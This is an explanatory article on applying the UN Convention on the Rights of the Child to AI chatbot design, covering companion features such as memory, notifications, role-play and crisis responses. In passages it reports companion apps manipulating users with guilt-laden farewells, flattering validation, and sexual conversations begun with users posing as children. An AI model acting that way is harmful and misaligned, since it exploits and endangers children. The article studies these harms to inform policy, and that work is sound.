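# Children's rights and the design and governance of AI chatbots

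## The Convention on the Rights of the Child and how it reaches AI companies

Children have rights under international law that are separate from those of their parents. The main source is the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), a treaty that covers everyone under 18 unless a country's own law sets adulthood earlier. Every UN member state except the United States has ratified the treaty, which makes it binding on them. It predates the public web, and its article on information, Article 17, deals with the mass media and children's books. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the independent experts who monitor the treaty, explained how it applies online in *General comment No. 25* (2021). The comment explicitly covers artificial intelligence, though it came out nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A general comment is the Committee's interpretation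 of the treaty and does not bind states as the treaty does, but courts and regulators give it weight.

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. A companion chatbot answers in a human-like way, can meet social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations, often with the help of persistent memory, which carries what a user said into later conversations. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is an assistant that its maker does not sell as a companion. In practice the two categories overlap, because people confide in assistants too. In 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, a coalition of child rights and digital rights groups told governments that it sees acute risks where companies present a general-purpose chatbot as a companion or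 confidant without adequate safeguards.

### How many children use them

In its statement *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (30 June 2026), UNICEF estimated that at least 20 million children in ten countries had used AI. About 13 million used it for learning and homework, and more than 2 million asked it for advice about things that worried them. The countries are Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. In each one, UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in their homes, along with about 1,000 of their parents or caregivers. UNICEF then scaled up the national shares using UN population data and estimates of how many children are online.

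Fieldwork ended in early 2025, and children's use of AI has almost certainly grown since. The survey's examples of "AI" included image generators such as Midjourney as well as ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Bing Chat, so the 20 million are not all chatbot users. UNICEF's "1 in 10" for children who take their worries to AI is a share of the children who use AI, not of all children. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents*, the brief behind the statement, reports that 38 per cent of the children on average had used AI and that 11 per cent of those had asked it about their worries. That is roughly 4 per cent of children who are online.

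The share of children who had used AI ranged from 18 to 50 per cent by country, and was higher among 15- to 17-year-olds (44 per cent) than 12- to 14-year-olds (33 per cent). Only 12 per cent of parents had ever used AI, which matters for any safeguard that depends on parents understanding the product. Use is higher in richer countries. UNICEF cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 64 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots, and an Italian study in which over 40 per cent of 15- to 19-year-olds turned to AI when sad, anxious or facing an important decision.

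The brief gives no figure for companionship. The closest use UNICEF reports is asking for advice about worries, alongside homework, finding information, making or editing images and videos, and translation. In one country, 21 per cent of children who used AI had asked it for such advice. UNICEF also cites a Brazilian study in which 10 per cent of internet-using children had discussed personal problems with generative AI. That is a share of all children online, so it is well above the 4 per cent in the ten-country data.

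### The general principles and evolving capacities

People who work on the Convention usually sort its rights into three groups. Protection covers freedom from violence, abuse and exploitation. Provision covers what a child needs to grow, such as health care and education. Participation covers having a say and the freedoms of expression and information. Public debate about chatbots is mostly about protection, but all three groups apply when a 15-year-old asks a chatbot where to get help with an eating disorder. She needs an answer that will not hurt her, she has a right to health, and she is seeking information.

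Four general principles guide how the Committee interprets the rest of the Convention. One of them, non-discrimination (Article 2), requires states to secure these rights for every child. In General comment No. 25, the Committee counts excluding children from digital services as a form of discrimination, along with automated decisions based on biased data. An age limit therefore restricts children's rights in one respect, even when its purpose is safety.

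Article 6 protects life, survival and development. The Committee lists the promotion of suicide among the online risks that states must address. It adds that digital devices should not replace in-person contact among children, or between children and their parents. This statement covers devices in general, but it applies most strongly to companion chatbots, which exist to provide company.

Under Article 12, a child who can form a view has the right to express it in all matters affecting the child, and adults must give that view due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The Committee asks states to ensure that digital service providers engage with children when developing products. The Committee itself heard from 709 children in 28 countries before it finished the general comment.

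The remaining principle, the best interests of the child, causes the most confusion and needs separate treatment below.

The idea of evolving capacities, from Article 5, runs through all four. Parents have the right and the duty to guide a child in a way that fits what the child can already manage. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 14* (2013) describes the progression: direction turns into reminders and advice, and later into an exchange between equals. Capacity also grows unevenly, so a 14-year-old may handle a blunt conversation about drugs well but a flattering chatbot badly. The Committee applies the same idea to parental monitoring, which should be proportionate and should loosen with age. Careless monitoring can keep a child from reaching a helpline or looking up something sensitive, and sometimes the parent is the person the child needs protection from.

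Neither a single cut-off at 18 nor a product with no age distinctions fits this well, since both treat a 17-year-old and a 9-year-old alike.

### What "best interests" means

Article 3 makes the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. In General comment No. 14, the Committee said that an adult's opinion of what is best does not override the duty to respect all of the child's rights, and that no right in the Convention outranks another. The Committee therefore rejected the view, common outside the field, that Article 3 lets a sensible adult decide what is good for a child.

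The Committee treats a child's best interests as a right that the child can invoke in court, a rule for choosing between two readings of a law, and a procedure. The procedure matters most for anyone designing or regulating a product. Roughly, the decision-maker first establishes the facts about the children concerned and identifies what bears on the case: their views, identity, family ties, safety, health, education and any particular vulnerability. When a decision affects many children, the government has to hear a representative sample of them. The decision-maker then weighs these factors, using the children's age and maturity to guide the balance between protecting them and letting them exercise their rights freely. The Committee prefers decisions that can change later, because children grow. Finally, the decision-maker explains the reasons for the decision.

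The duty to give reasons gives the procedure its force. As a "primary" consideration, children's interests start with extra weight, but they do not always prevail. For adoption, the Convention uses a stronger word, "paramount". A decision-maker who lets something else prevail must name it and explain why it counted for more in that case. A general remark that other considerations took priority is not enough.

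The concept has a bad history all the same. The Committee itself records that governments have used it to justify racist policies, and parents to fight custody battles. Livingstone, Cantwell and colleagues (2024), in *The best interests of the child in the digital environment*, describe how the same thing can happen with technology. They set out five misuses:

- Putting "best interests" in place of children's rights, as if a reference to the one took care of the other.
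- Letting a self-appointed authority declare what the best interests are, without evidence, qualified professionals or the children themselves.
- Treating all children alike, whatever their age and capacity.
- Picking out whichever right suits the company and calling the result best interests.
- Invoking best interests where a plain right already settles the matter, which makes the right look negotiable.

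Livingstone and her co-authors use Meta as their main example because it wrote a best interests framework for its product developers. Three of the framework's six considerations concern families, parents and guardians, and none refers to known harms or the long-term effects of use. One consideration puts children's needs ahead of Meta's commercial interests, but the illustrations Meta gave were private-by-default teen accounts, a tool prompting users to take a break, and limits on adults messaging teenagers. Livingstone and her co-authors call these measures valuable but point out that none limits how Meta makes money from children's data. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, funded the study, and its founder, Beeban Kidron, is a co-author. That is a reason to check the argument against the Committee's own text, which supports most of it.

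Livingstone and colleagues insist that states, not companies, determine children's best interests. Yet under the UK's children's code for online services, which they cite with approval, companies are to make best interests a primary consideration when they process children's data. These positions are consistent only if we separate assessment from determination, as the Committee does. Assessment means gathering and balancing the relevant elements, and a company can do much of it, including through a child rights impact assessment. Determination is the formal decision, with strict safeguards, and a company with money at stake should not make it. Livingstone and colleagues want each state to give that decision to an independent body, and where none exists, the company's own view is in practice final.

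NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued to stop a 2022 California law that told online businesses to consider children's best interests, and courts had blocked the law by early 2024. NetChoice argued that the phrase is inherently subjective, so companies would have to guess what it meant and face penalties if they guessed wrong. Livingstone and her co-authors reply that an independent determination, built on an impact assessment, removes the subjectivity. That claim is too strong, because two careful panels could weigh the same facts differently, and the Committee accepts that the concept is flexible. But the procedure does put the weighing in writing, where children, courts and critics can challenge it.

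### The test for limits on expression

Article 13 gives a child the freedom to seek, receive and pass on information and ideas of all kinds. A child who asks a chatbot a question is using that freedom, and a filter that blocks the answer restricts it. Under paragraph 59 of the Committee's General comment No. 25, any limit on children's expression online, including filters and other safety measures, must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The reasons for it should be transparent and explained to children in language that suits their age. According to Child Rights Connect, a network of children's rights organisations, the Committee added the duties of transparency and explanation to the final text.

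In the usual human rights sense, a restriction is "lawful" if a law provides for it, "necessary" if it serves a legitimate purpose that no milder measure would achieve, and "proportionate" if the burden on the child is not excessive relative to the gain. Article 13 lists the legitimate purposes as the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. The child's own good is not on the list, so restrictions meant to protect children have to be justified through public health or through other articles, such as Article 19 on violence and abuse, or Article 17, which encourages guidelines against material harmful to children.

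A chatbot that refuses every question about sex from anyone under 18 would fail the necessity test. Keeping sexual role-play away from children is a sound aim, but a narrower filter could block the role-play and still let the chatbot explain contraception. The blanket refusal also conflicts with the view of the Committee on the Rights of the Child that children should have confidential access to trustworthy health information and that content controls should be used only to block harmful material.

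The condition "lawful" fits this example awkwardly, because a private company needs no statute to decline a topic and the Committee addressed paragraph 59 to states. However, the Committee also asks states to ensure that service providers enforce moderation rules that meet the same three conditions. For a rule that a company adopts voluntarily, necessity, proportionality and an honest explanation matter most.

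Bans have to pass the test too. The Committee also wrote that states should ensure automated systems do not influence children's behaviour or emotions. Read literally, that would cover almost any companion chatbot and many tutoring programs. The 5Rights Foundation coalition relies on this statement when it asks governments to prohibit manipulative design, including human-like chatbots, until companies can show that their products are safe and respect children's rights. Such a ban might be justified for some products and ages, but it would still need evidence that design changes short of a ban do not work.

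The Committee calls for robust age verification to keep children from goods and services that are illegal for them, such as weapons and gambling. It does not ask for verification across ordinary services, and it lists mandatory identity checks among the practices that can intrude on children's privacy. A government that wants age checks on a chatbot therefore has to justify them.

### Who has to comply

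The Convention binds states and reaches companies through national law. Under General comment No. 25, states should require businesses to carry out and publish child rights impact assessments, explain their terms of service in words children can follow, and provide prompt remedies. Complaints should be free and confidential, and a company's own complaints process must not prevent a child from going to court. The general comment also recognises that a business can contribute to violence against children through the way it designs a service, even if it commits no harmful act itself.

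Article 3 does not seem to bind the company behind a general-purpose chatbot directly. It mentions private social welfare institutions, but Livingstone and colleagues think digital services fall outside that phrase, with rare exceptions. A counselling chatbot that a health service offers in place of a human counsellor would be a harder case, because the Committee extends the phrase to private bodies that provide critical services on behalf of government or alongside it.

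Companies also have a responsibility to respect human rights under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in June 2011. The other two parts of the principles are the state's duty to protect human rights and access to remedy for people whose rights a company has harmed. To respect human rights, a company must avoid infringing them and deal with the harms it is involved in. According to the official commentary, this responsibility applies wherever a company operates, whether or not the local government meets its own obligations, and goes beyond complying with local law. The principles' weakness is that no court hears claims under them, so they work as a public standard for judging companies and a template for legislators.

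The US position on the Convention matters because most of the large chatbot companies are American. According to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, the United States signed the Convention on 16 February 1995 but has not ratified it. Ratification needs the Senate's consent, and in 2015 the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child* still treated a request for that consent as something President Obama might make. Livingstone and her co-authors hold that signature obliges the United States not to act contrary to the treaty. The customary rule is narrower, requiring only that a signatory not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, so Congress is free to pass no law on chatbots. Livingstone and her co-authors also suggest, in a footnote and without argument, that the Convention has become customary international law, but that would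 be little practical help to an American child.

The United States has not ratified the Convention, so the treaty does not oblige it to regulate its AI companies. The Committee on the Rights of the Child asks states to consider controlling what their businesses do to children abroad, but that request has no force for a government outside the treaty. Pressure on these companies has to come from the countries where the children live. Brazil's data protection law, for example, allows companies to process children's data only in the child's best interest, and the UK code applies to services that children in Britain are likely to use. A company may extend the protections it builds for those countries to American teenagers, but the Convention does not require it to.

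The UN has one forum that does not depend on ratification, the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine every member state's human rights record in turn. On 10 November 2026 the United States failed to take part in its review for the second time. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) describes missing two reviews as unprecedented in the procedure's nearly 20 years.

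## What UNICEF's guidance asks of a companion chatbot, feature by feature

UNICEF has published three versions of its guidance on applying the Convention to AI. It released a draft in September 2020 and invited comments from governments, companies, academics and the public, including children. A second version followed in 2021, which a group of governments and businesses tested and wrote up their experiences of using. The current version, *Guidance on AI and children* 3.0, dates from December 2025 and draws on an expert consultation and a study with children and caregivers in twelve countries. Its new topics include AI companions, AI-generated sexual abuse images and child labour in the AI supply chain.

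The guidance sets ten requirements, covering regulation and oversight, safety, data and privacy, non-discrimination, transparency and accountability, responsible business practice, children's best interests and development, inclusion, preparing children for a future with AI, and the wider conditions that make child-centred AI possible. UNICEF cannot enforce them. On 1 December 2026 its head, Catherine Russell, called for stronger government oversight of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *UNICEF chief urges tighter AI regulation to protect children* (2026).

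In June 2026 UNICEF published *When AI becomes a friend*, a policy brief on chatbots. The brief compares how six jurisdictions regulated chatbots as of May 2026 and finds that few places have adopted rules written for them. UNICEF used the same analysis to write separate recommendations for companies across the AI life cycle, and warns them not to treat these as a checklist for complying with national law. It also says that the recommendations may apply differently to developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them into use. In a companion app these are often different companies. The developer largely determines how the underlying model responds to a mention of suicide, while the deployer writes the character and decides when the app sends notifications.

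UNICEF staff had been more specific a year earlier, while the guidance was still under revision. In *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, Firmino and Vosloo (2025) recommended that developers of systems that offer companionship give them thorough safety training, make them disclose that they are not human, and never intentionally design them to create emotional dependency. The systems should also detect risky conversations and direct a child who discloses a danger to support. Any system that manipulates and harms children should be illegal.

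Neither the ten requirements nor this list mentions push notifications or persistent memory. To turn a requirement into a phone setting, a designer has to work out which articles of the Convention apply to the feature, what limit they imply, and whether protecting the child in this way would reduce her freedom.

### Claims to be human or to have feelings

Children readily attribute feelings and intentions to chatbots, which psychologists call anthropomorphism. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies, published between 2022 and August 2025, of chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Four things encouraged children to treat a chatbot as a person: a human-like persona, help that adapts to the child, supportive companionship, and a non-human character such as a fantasy creature. Fluent conversation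 is enough to produce the effect, so designers will not remove it by replacing a human face with a cartoon dragon.

One of the five outcomes in the review is what Jayathilake and Ma call dual consciousness, in which a child knows that the chatbot is a machine but still responds to it socially. This is consistent with a British survey in which 35 per cent of children aged 9 to 17 told the charity Internet Matters that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or certain health conditions, 50 per cent said so.

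However, Jayathilake and Ma's review included only studies of chatbots meant for children, so it would tend to leave out research on companion apps that companies aim at adults but teenagers use anyway.

Articles 13 and 17 of the Convention give children a right to information, and Article 14 protects their freedom of thought. A child who is mistaken about what she is talking to cannot exercise either right very well. A chatbot should therefore not tell a child that it is human or that it has emotions or a past. A notice in the terms of service is not enough, because a child can know she is talking to a chatbot and still lose sight of it. The chatbot needs to remind her when it matters, for instance when she asks whether it loves her.

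A chatbot can stop claiming to have feelings or a past with little loss of helpfulness. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) describes a two-day workshop where company staff, child-safety groups and academics wrote two replies to a teenager whose best friend gets jealous. Both replies gave the same practical advice, but in the more intense version the chatbot also claimed to have gone through jealousy in friendships at the teenager's age. This was a thought experiment, and nobody measured how teenagers reacted to the two replies, but it shows that a company can adjust such human-like cues separately from the content.

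Protection and participation mostly require the same thing here, except in play, which Article 31 protects. A child who asks for a story about a furious pirate is not deceived when the pirate is furious, and interrupting every scene with a disclaimer would spoil the game without any benefit. The limit should apply when the chatbot speaks as itself or when the child asks a sincere question.

### Constant validation

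Companion apps tend to agree with their users, partly because of how companies build the models. Vosloo and Aptel (2025) note in *Beyond algorithms* that human reviewers give higher scores to models that flatter them a little. They worry that a chatbot that always approves could encourage a shy child to stay indoors even more. Firmino and Vosloo add that unconditional acceptance may foster dependency or even narcissistic traits.

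The evidence for these harms is indirect. Drawing on research on the adolescent brain, Neugnot-Cerioli argues that teenagers learn social skills partly by changing their behaviour when a friend reacts badly and they didn't expect it. A chatbot that always approves doesn't give them that experience. The argument is plausible, but the studies behind it concern peers, and the long-term effect of a flattering chatbot on a 14-year-old is unknown. The closest experiment she cites is about effort, not flattery. High-school mathematics students who practised with a GPT-4 tutor did better during practice, but those with a standard chat interface did worse once they lost access. A version that gave hints instead of answers reduced this harm.

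Articles 6 (on development), 12 and 14 all apply. Article 12 requires giving a child's view due weight, which means considering it and sometimes disagreeing. A chatbot that endorses whatever a child writes gives her view no weight. Protection and participation are therefore compatible, provided that the rule restricts agreement and not warmth. A boy who is afraid to tell his family that he is gay needs acceptance, but he also needs an honest answer if he asks whether running away tonight is a good idea. After its workshop, Neugnot-Cerioli's team found that it had to separate supportive tone from agreement and flattery in its rating scheme, because the broad category was too vague to audit. A company could test for the difference by checking how often its model endorses false or dangerous statements from users who say they are under 18.

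### Notifications and goodbyes

Vosloo and Aptel point out that companion apps start conversations themselves, with text messages, images and voice notes. They add that such invitations may be especially hard to resist for children from cultures where refusing an offer is rude. According to NE Herald's *Banning kids from social media won't solve the problem*, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has listed persistent notifications among addictive design features, alongside infinite scroll and autoplay.

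Unlike a news alert, a message from a chatbot character looks like a friend getting in touch. It interrupts rest and play, which Article 31 protects, and if it is sent to raise usage figures, it comes close to the exploitation that Article 36 forbids. A companion app should therefore send a child no unprompted messages in the character's voice. It can still send reminders she has set for herself, such as one to revise for Thursday's test, because they carry out her own decision. Blocking unprompted messages while allowing these reminders supports both protection and participation.

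The evidence is strongest for messages that discourage leaving. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, analysed 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The apps responded to more than a third of them with an emotional tactic, such as appealing to guilt or hinting at something the user was about to miss. In controlled chats with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger drove the increase, rather than enjoyment, which undercuts the defence that people stay because they like it. The experiments included only adults, but there is no obvious reason to expect children to find leaving easier.

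A child's decision to stop talking is a view on a matter that affects her. So when she says goodbye, the chatbot should simply say goodbye back, unless her farewell sounds like a suicide note.

UNICEF's July 2025 wording is weak because it rules out only systems *intentionally* designed to create dependency. A company can create dependency without intending to. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that training or selecting models on how long people stay creates an incentive for relationship-like behaviour. Regulators would do better to look at the effect and at what the company optimises for, both of which they can check, than at the designers' intentions.

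### Romantic and sexual role-play

Firmino surveyed more than 100 AI companions for a thesis at the Geneva Graduate Institute and analysed 11 in depth, telling them she was a child. Most gave replies that raised serious safety concerns, and some began explicit sexual conversations straight away. One acknowledged that the law prohibited this and carried on. Only one app showed strong protection: it asked her age, adjusted its answers and urged her to report harmful behaviour. Eleven apps is a small sample, and companies have changed their products since 2025, but the one good result shows that such protection was technically possible at the time.

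Article 34 obliges states to protect children from sexual exploitation, so sexual role-play with a child should be ruled out without weighing it against other rights. Other cases are harder. Article 13 and the right to health in Article 24 cover questions about sex, as the contraception example showed, and older teenagers read and write love stories. A workable rule is that a chatbot can help a 16-year-old write a romance between two characters but should decline to act as her boyfriend. Some 16-year-olds will find this patronising, but here protection outweighs their participation, because a simulated partner that is always available and never objects combines most of the other features on this list.

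In Firmino's research, about 28 per cent of the apps featured hyper-feminised characters for romantic or sexual interaction, while about 1 per cent featured male counterparts. She argues that this teaches boys a distorted view of women and pressures girls to match it, which makes the non-discrimination rule in Article 2 relevant.

All of this depends on identifying which users are children, and many of the apps only asked users to state their age, or let guests in without asking. UNICEF staff want robust age assurance, meaning better ways to establish a user's age, but this can intrude on privacy. The first and simpler duty is to treat a user who says she is 14 as a 14-year-old. This requires no identity check, but most of the apps Firmino tested failed to do it.

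### Crisis response

When a child tells a chatbot that she wants to die, Article 6 and Article 24 require a response that helps to keep her alive. Neugnot-Cerioli reports that evaluations testing consumer chatbots with prompts about adolescent health crises found inconsistent safeguards and raised particular concern about companion products. She also cites a meta-analysis in which conversational agents showed some potential to reduce depression and distress, though the studies were short and their results varied widely. Scope seems to explain the difference, since purpose-built tools with a connection to human help look more promising than open-ended companions.

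UNICEF recommends identifying and stopping interactions based on risky content and behaviour, and redirecting children who disclose a risk of harm. Simply ending the conversation could hurt the children who make these disclosures. A child who has just shared a frightening thought, and sees the chat close with a phone number, may conclude that she should not have said it. A better reading is that the chatbot should stop the role-play, keep answering, ask whether she is in danger now and help her reach a person.

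Protection and participation conflict most sharply over who else finds out what a child discloses. Alerting parents could save the child's life, but it could also inform the person who is hurting the child, and children who expect an alert may stop disclosing. Articles 13 and 16 both weigh against automatic alerts. A defensible rule is to contact someone outside the conversation only when danger looks imminent, to tell the child that this is happening, and to let the child name a trusted adult in advance. No study cited here compares such a rule with automatic alerts, so a company that adopts either should track the results.

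### Using conversations for advertising or training

The apps that Firmino reviewed routinely collected photos, voice notes, locations, health details and information about sexual behaviour, often despite promises of total privacy. The developers of some apps admitted using such data to train models or improve their advertising. No developer disclosed carrying out a data protection impact assessment or a child rights impact assessment. These are structured studies of a product's effects, and they would have required someone to consider whether these practices were acceptable.

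In General comment No. 25, the Committee on the Rights of the Child told states to prohibit by law the profiling or targeting of children for commercial purposes. That rule already settles whether a company may show personalised advertisements to a grieving 13-year-old, so running a best-interests analysis on the question is one of the mistakes Livingstone and her co-authors describe. Vosloo and Aptel explain that companion data is worse than browsing data because a chatbot that flatters a child based on what she has told it is well placed to draw out more, which makes the flattery more precise.

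Whether to train on children's conversations is less clear-cut. Article 16 points towards leaving them out, particularly since a company can delete a stored message but cannot easily remove its influence from a trained model. But models that have learned nothing from teenagers may understand them worse, and Neugnot-Cerioli notes that the same sensitive data could help researchers see how adolescents use these systems. Inclusion is also one of UNICEF's ten requirements. A company can respect both concerns by keeping children's conversations out of training unless the child agrees to it separately from the terms of use, in words she can follow, and by not reducing the service if she refuses.

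### Persistent memory for a lonely 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old girl changed schools in September, has not made friends, and talks to a companion app most evenings. The app's maker has to decide what to do with what she tells it. The app could store everything and bring it up later, start every conversation blank, or do something in between.

The Committee's procedure for best interests begins with the facts. SickKids' *AI chatbots and companions*, an issue brief from a Canadian children's hospital, warns that an isolated child may choose to talk to a chatbot instead of her peers. Neugnot-Cerioli reports a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which adolescents with poorer family and peer relationships, more stress and more anxiety were especially drawn to chatbots with a more relational style. In an experiment with adults by Kirk and colleagues, people who received more relational replies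 over four weeks showed growing signs of attachment and came to see the system more as a companion than a tool. Another team found that people who spent more time each day with a chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it, though lonely people may use chatbots more. None of these studies isolates the effect of memory, but they suggest that whatever makes the chatbot feel more like a friend will affect this girl more than most of her classmates.

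She may also gain from it. A review of AI companions by the American Institute for Boys and Men (2025), a research organisation, lists relief from loneliness and a place to practise social skills among their hoped-for benefits. Memory could improve that practice. If she rehearses on Monday how to ask a classmate to lunch, the chatbot can ask her on Tuesday how it went.

The right to privacy, under Article 16, is the strongest objection to an app storing everything a teenager tells it. Stored conversations become a file on her moods, her parents' arguments and whom she likes, and Neugnot-Cerioli points out that a system can infer such a profile even from things a teenager never meant to share. A leak, a sale of the company or a curious parent could expose it. Any interference with privacy has to be necessary, and the app could instead store only what she chooses.

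Removing a chatbot's memory affects a child's freedom of expression under Article 13 less than it might seem. She can still ask anything and get an answer, and she may speak more freely if she knows that the app keeps no record. She does lose continuity, and with it some of the play that Article 31 protects, such as a fantasy story that runs for weeks. But Article 31 also protects rest and leisure, and she has only so much time in the evening. If a chatbot that remembers her makes it easier to skip drama club, she loses some leisure too.

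She may well want the app to remember her. Article 12 gives that wish real weight at 15, more than at 9, so the company cannot simply decide for her that memory is bad for lonely people. But it can respect her view without guessing it in advance, by leaving memory off by default and letting her turn it on. The company should also have asked a range of teenagers, including isolated ones, before it chose the default for all of them.

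Under Article 3, the company's interest in keeping her as a user starts with less weight than her own interests. The deciding factor is that one possible mistake is worse than the other. If memory starts off and she would have benefited from it, she loses some convenience until she changes the setting. If it starts on and harms her, then by spring there is a long record and an attachment, and turning memory off will undo neither. UNICEF's *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Motion*, a review written with the consultancy Tech Legality, makes the general point that effects on children may be harder to reverse than to prevent. People also tend to leave default settings alone, so for many users the default will determine whether memory is on.

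The resulting setting for a 15-year-old would be this:

- Memory between conversations is off when she opens an account, and the app does not prompt her to turn it on.
- If she turns it on, the app stores only the items she picks, in a list that she can read, correct and delete.
- Each item expires after 90 days unless she renews it.
- The app uses the items to answer her and for nothing else, which excludes notifications, advertising and training.
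- Her parents can see whether memory is on but cannot read the list.

Memories expire after ninety days, roughly a school term, because a girl who is new in September may have friends by Christmas, and the app should not keep treating her as the person who cried about lunch. Because of her evolving capacities, her parents learn enough to start a conversation with her but do not see what she told the app. For a 10-year-old, the same reasoning would probably lead to no memory at all, and for a 17-year-old, the app might suggest items for her to approve.

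### Are the principles too general to decide this?

An engineer might object that the answer above came from the author's common sense, not from the Convention. The treaty does not mention AI. UN officials and child-protection organisations evidently saw a need for more detail, since the November 2025 joint statement on AI and children's rights, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2025), includes its own recommendations. A clever advocate could also cite the same five articles in favour of memory that is on by default, stressing development, play and the girl's wish for company.

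Vosloo and Aptel, writing from within UNICEF, give a competing answer. They write that where there is doubt about some aspect of the technology, companies should not make it available to children. There is certainly doubt about memory, so their advice, taken literally, would mean removing it for everyone under 18.

Any honest reading of the articles rules out using a child's confidences for advertising, because the Committee has called for a ban on commercial profiling of children. It also rules out hidden storage, because a child cannot correct or delete what she cannot see. Several of the apps Firmino examined would have failed to meet these restrictions.

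The choice between an opt-in for limited memory and a ban is closer. The necessity test favours the opt-in, because it removes most of the risk and leaves the teenager more freedom. This assumes that teenagers who switch on limited memory do not become markedly more dependent on the chatbot. If a trial showed that they did, Vosloo and Aptel's answer, a ban, would be right. The principles cannot establish whether the assumption is true, but they are not meaningless, because they show that the answer depends on it.

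They also lead to different answers for different products. Suppose the girl used a mathematics tutor that recorded her trouble with quadratic equations. That information is hardly intimate, it helps her learn, and it gives her no reason to prefer the tutor to people, so memory could reasonably be on by default.

The objection is right that nothing in the Convention implies 90 days rather than 60 or 120, and a regulator who wants companies to behave alike will have to pick a number. It is also right that the proposed setting leaves a problem unsolved. A girl who mentions feeling hopeless once a week for two months is in more trouble than any single conversation reveals, and an app without memory will miss the pattern. Storing a hidden risk score would catch it, but would also create a secret mental health record on a child. The score would serve her right to life and development under Article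 6 and intrude on her privacy under Article 16, and the articles alone do not settle the question. I lean towards having the app ask her, in the first such conversation, whether she wants it to keep a note.

 That keeps the decision with her, though a child in that state may not be able to make it well.

Better evidence would narrow most of these disagreements, and companies are best placed to collect it. The American Institute for Boys and Men proposes that makers of AI companions should have to prove a product before they scale it. For memory, that would mean a trial with teenagers who have agreed to take part. The trial would run for at least a school term, compare the opt-in list with no memory, and measure loneliness, time with friends and difficulty stopping use.

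## UNICEF's child rights impact assessment, worked through on a companion app

A trial of one memory setting tests only that feature. Before running it, a company has to recognise that memory, notifications and story-writing all matter, and that a fix for one may damage another. A child rights impact assessment identifies these issues by covering all the rights in the Convention, ideally before launch and again whenever the product changes. The data protection impact assessment that UK and EU law requires is narrower because it covers only the risks of processing personal data.

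### Where the assessments come from

The idea is slightly older than the Convention. Mukherjee, Pothong and Livingstone (2021), in *Child Rights Impact Assessment*, credit the legal scholar Michael Freeman with the "child impact statement" in 1987. Governments adopted it first. In 2001 Louise Sylwander, Sweden's first ombudsman for children, described such assessments as a concrete way to carry out Article 3, the best interests rule. By 2021 public bodies in Flanders, Finland, Scotland, Spain, Sweden and Wales, among other places, were assessing their own plans, and UNICEF's partnerships had taken the method to countries such as India, Rwanda and Colombia.

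The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child set out the minimum content of a child rights impact assessment in General comment No. 14. Assessors must use the Convention and its optional protocols, the treaties that supplement it, as their framework, and must consider how a measure's effects differ between children. They can draw on input from children, civil society, experts and government departments, as well as on research. Their analysis should propose changes or alternatives, and it should be public. In General comment No. 16, on business, the Committee added that governments should monitor companies partly by asking children directly how business affects them.

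General comment No. 25 extended this to digital services. It calls on states to require companies to carry out and disclose assessments, and to make assessments mandatory for the states' own laws, budgets and administrative decisions about the digital environment. In a joint letter, 5Rights Foundation (2026) and other groups argued that the general comment makes technology companies responsible for age-appropriate design. That is a fair reading of who has to do the work, although only national law can compel a company to do it.

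The texts also differ on how much to publish. The Committee speaks of disclosing the assessments. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company that poses severe risks should report formally and give outsiders enough information to judge its response, without endangering the people affected or breaching legitimate commercial confidentiality. A careful summary could meet the Guiding Principles' standard but fall short of the Committee's.

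### UNICEF's toolbox

UNICEF's first child rights impact assessment tool for the technology industry was for mobile operators. Staff answered yes or no to statements about their company, supplied evidence, and received a heat map of problem areas. The tool led several telecommunications companies to try an assessment. However, it dealt mainly with internal processes and recommended outside consultation without requiring it.

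In 2023 UNICEF engaged BSR, a nonprofit business network and consultancy, to review current practice and help develop a broader replacement, which became the D-CRIA Toolbox of 2025. UNICEF's *Assessing child rights impacts in relation to the digital environment* presents it as suitable for every company that develops, deploys or uses digital technology, including AI. Both the developer of a language model and the maker of a companion app that runs on that model could therefore use the toolbox. Its main part is an Excel workbook with reference texts, steps to complete and automatic outputs. UNICEF's *Guidance for Assessors* explains how to use the workbook and turn findings into precise statements of impact, and it includes sample recommendations. The toolbox also contains a quick start guide, advice on involving children, answers to common questions, and slides for persuading colleagues that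 an assessment is worth doing.

There is no single official method. *Child Rights Impact Assessments in Relation to the Digital Environment*, a January 2025 review by Erwin-Rose, Darnton and Ogunleye of BSR, compared existing guides and published assessments and found that almost all share seven steps. The team defines the scope, gathers data, consults children and experts, assesses risks and opportunities, decides what to do, communicates the findings, and keeps checking afterwards. Mukherjee and her co-authors list eight, adding a quick screening at the start to see whether a full assessment is necessary.

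### Scoping an invented app

The illustration that follows takes an imaginary companion app through these steps. The app, its users and all its figures are invented.

Wren has one million users, of whom 200,000 gave an age between 13 and 17 when they signed up. Users talk to characters they design. The app keeps every conversation indefinitely and, if a user stays away for a day, sends a message in the character's voice. In its story mode, the user and a character write fiction together. After a newspaper article about teenagers who cannot stop using Wren, the chief executive proposes banning everyone under 18.

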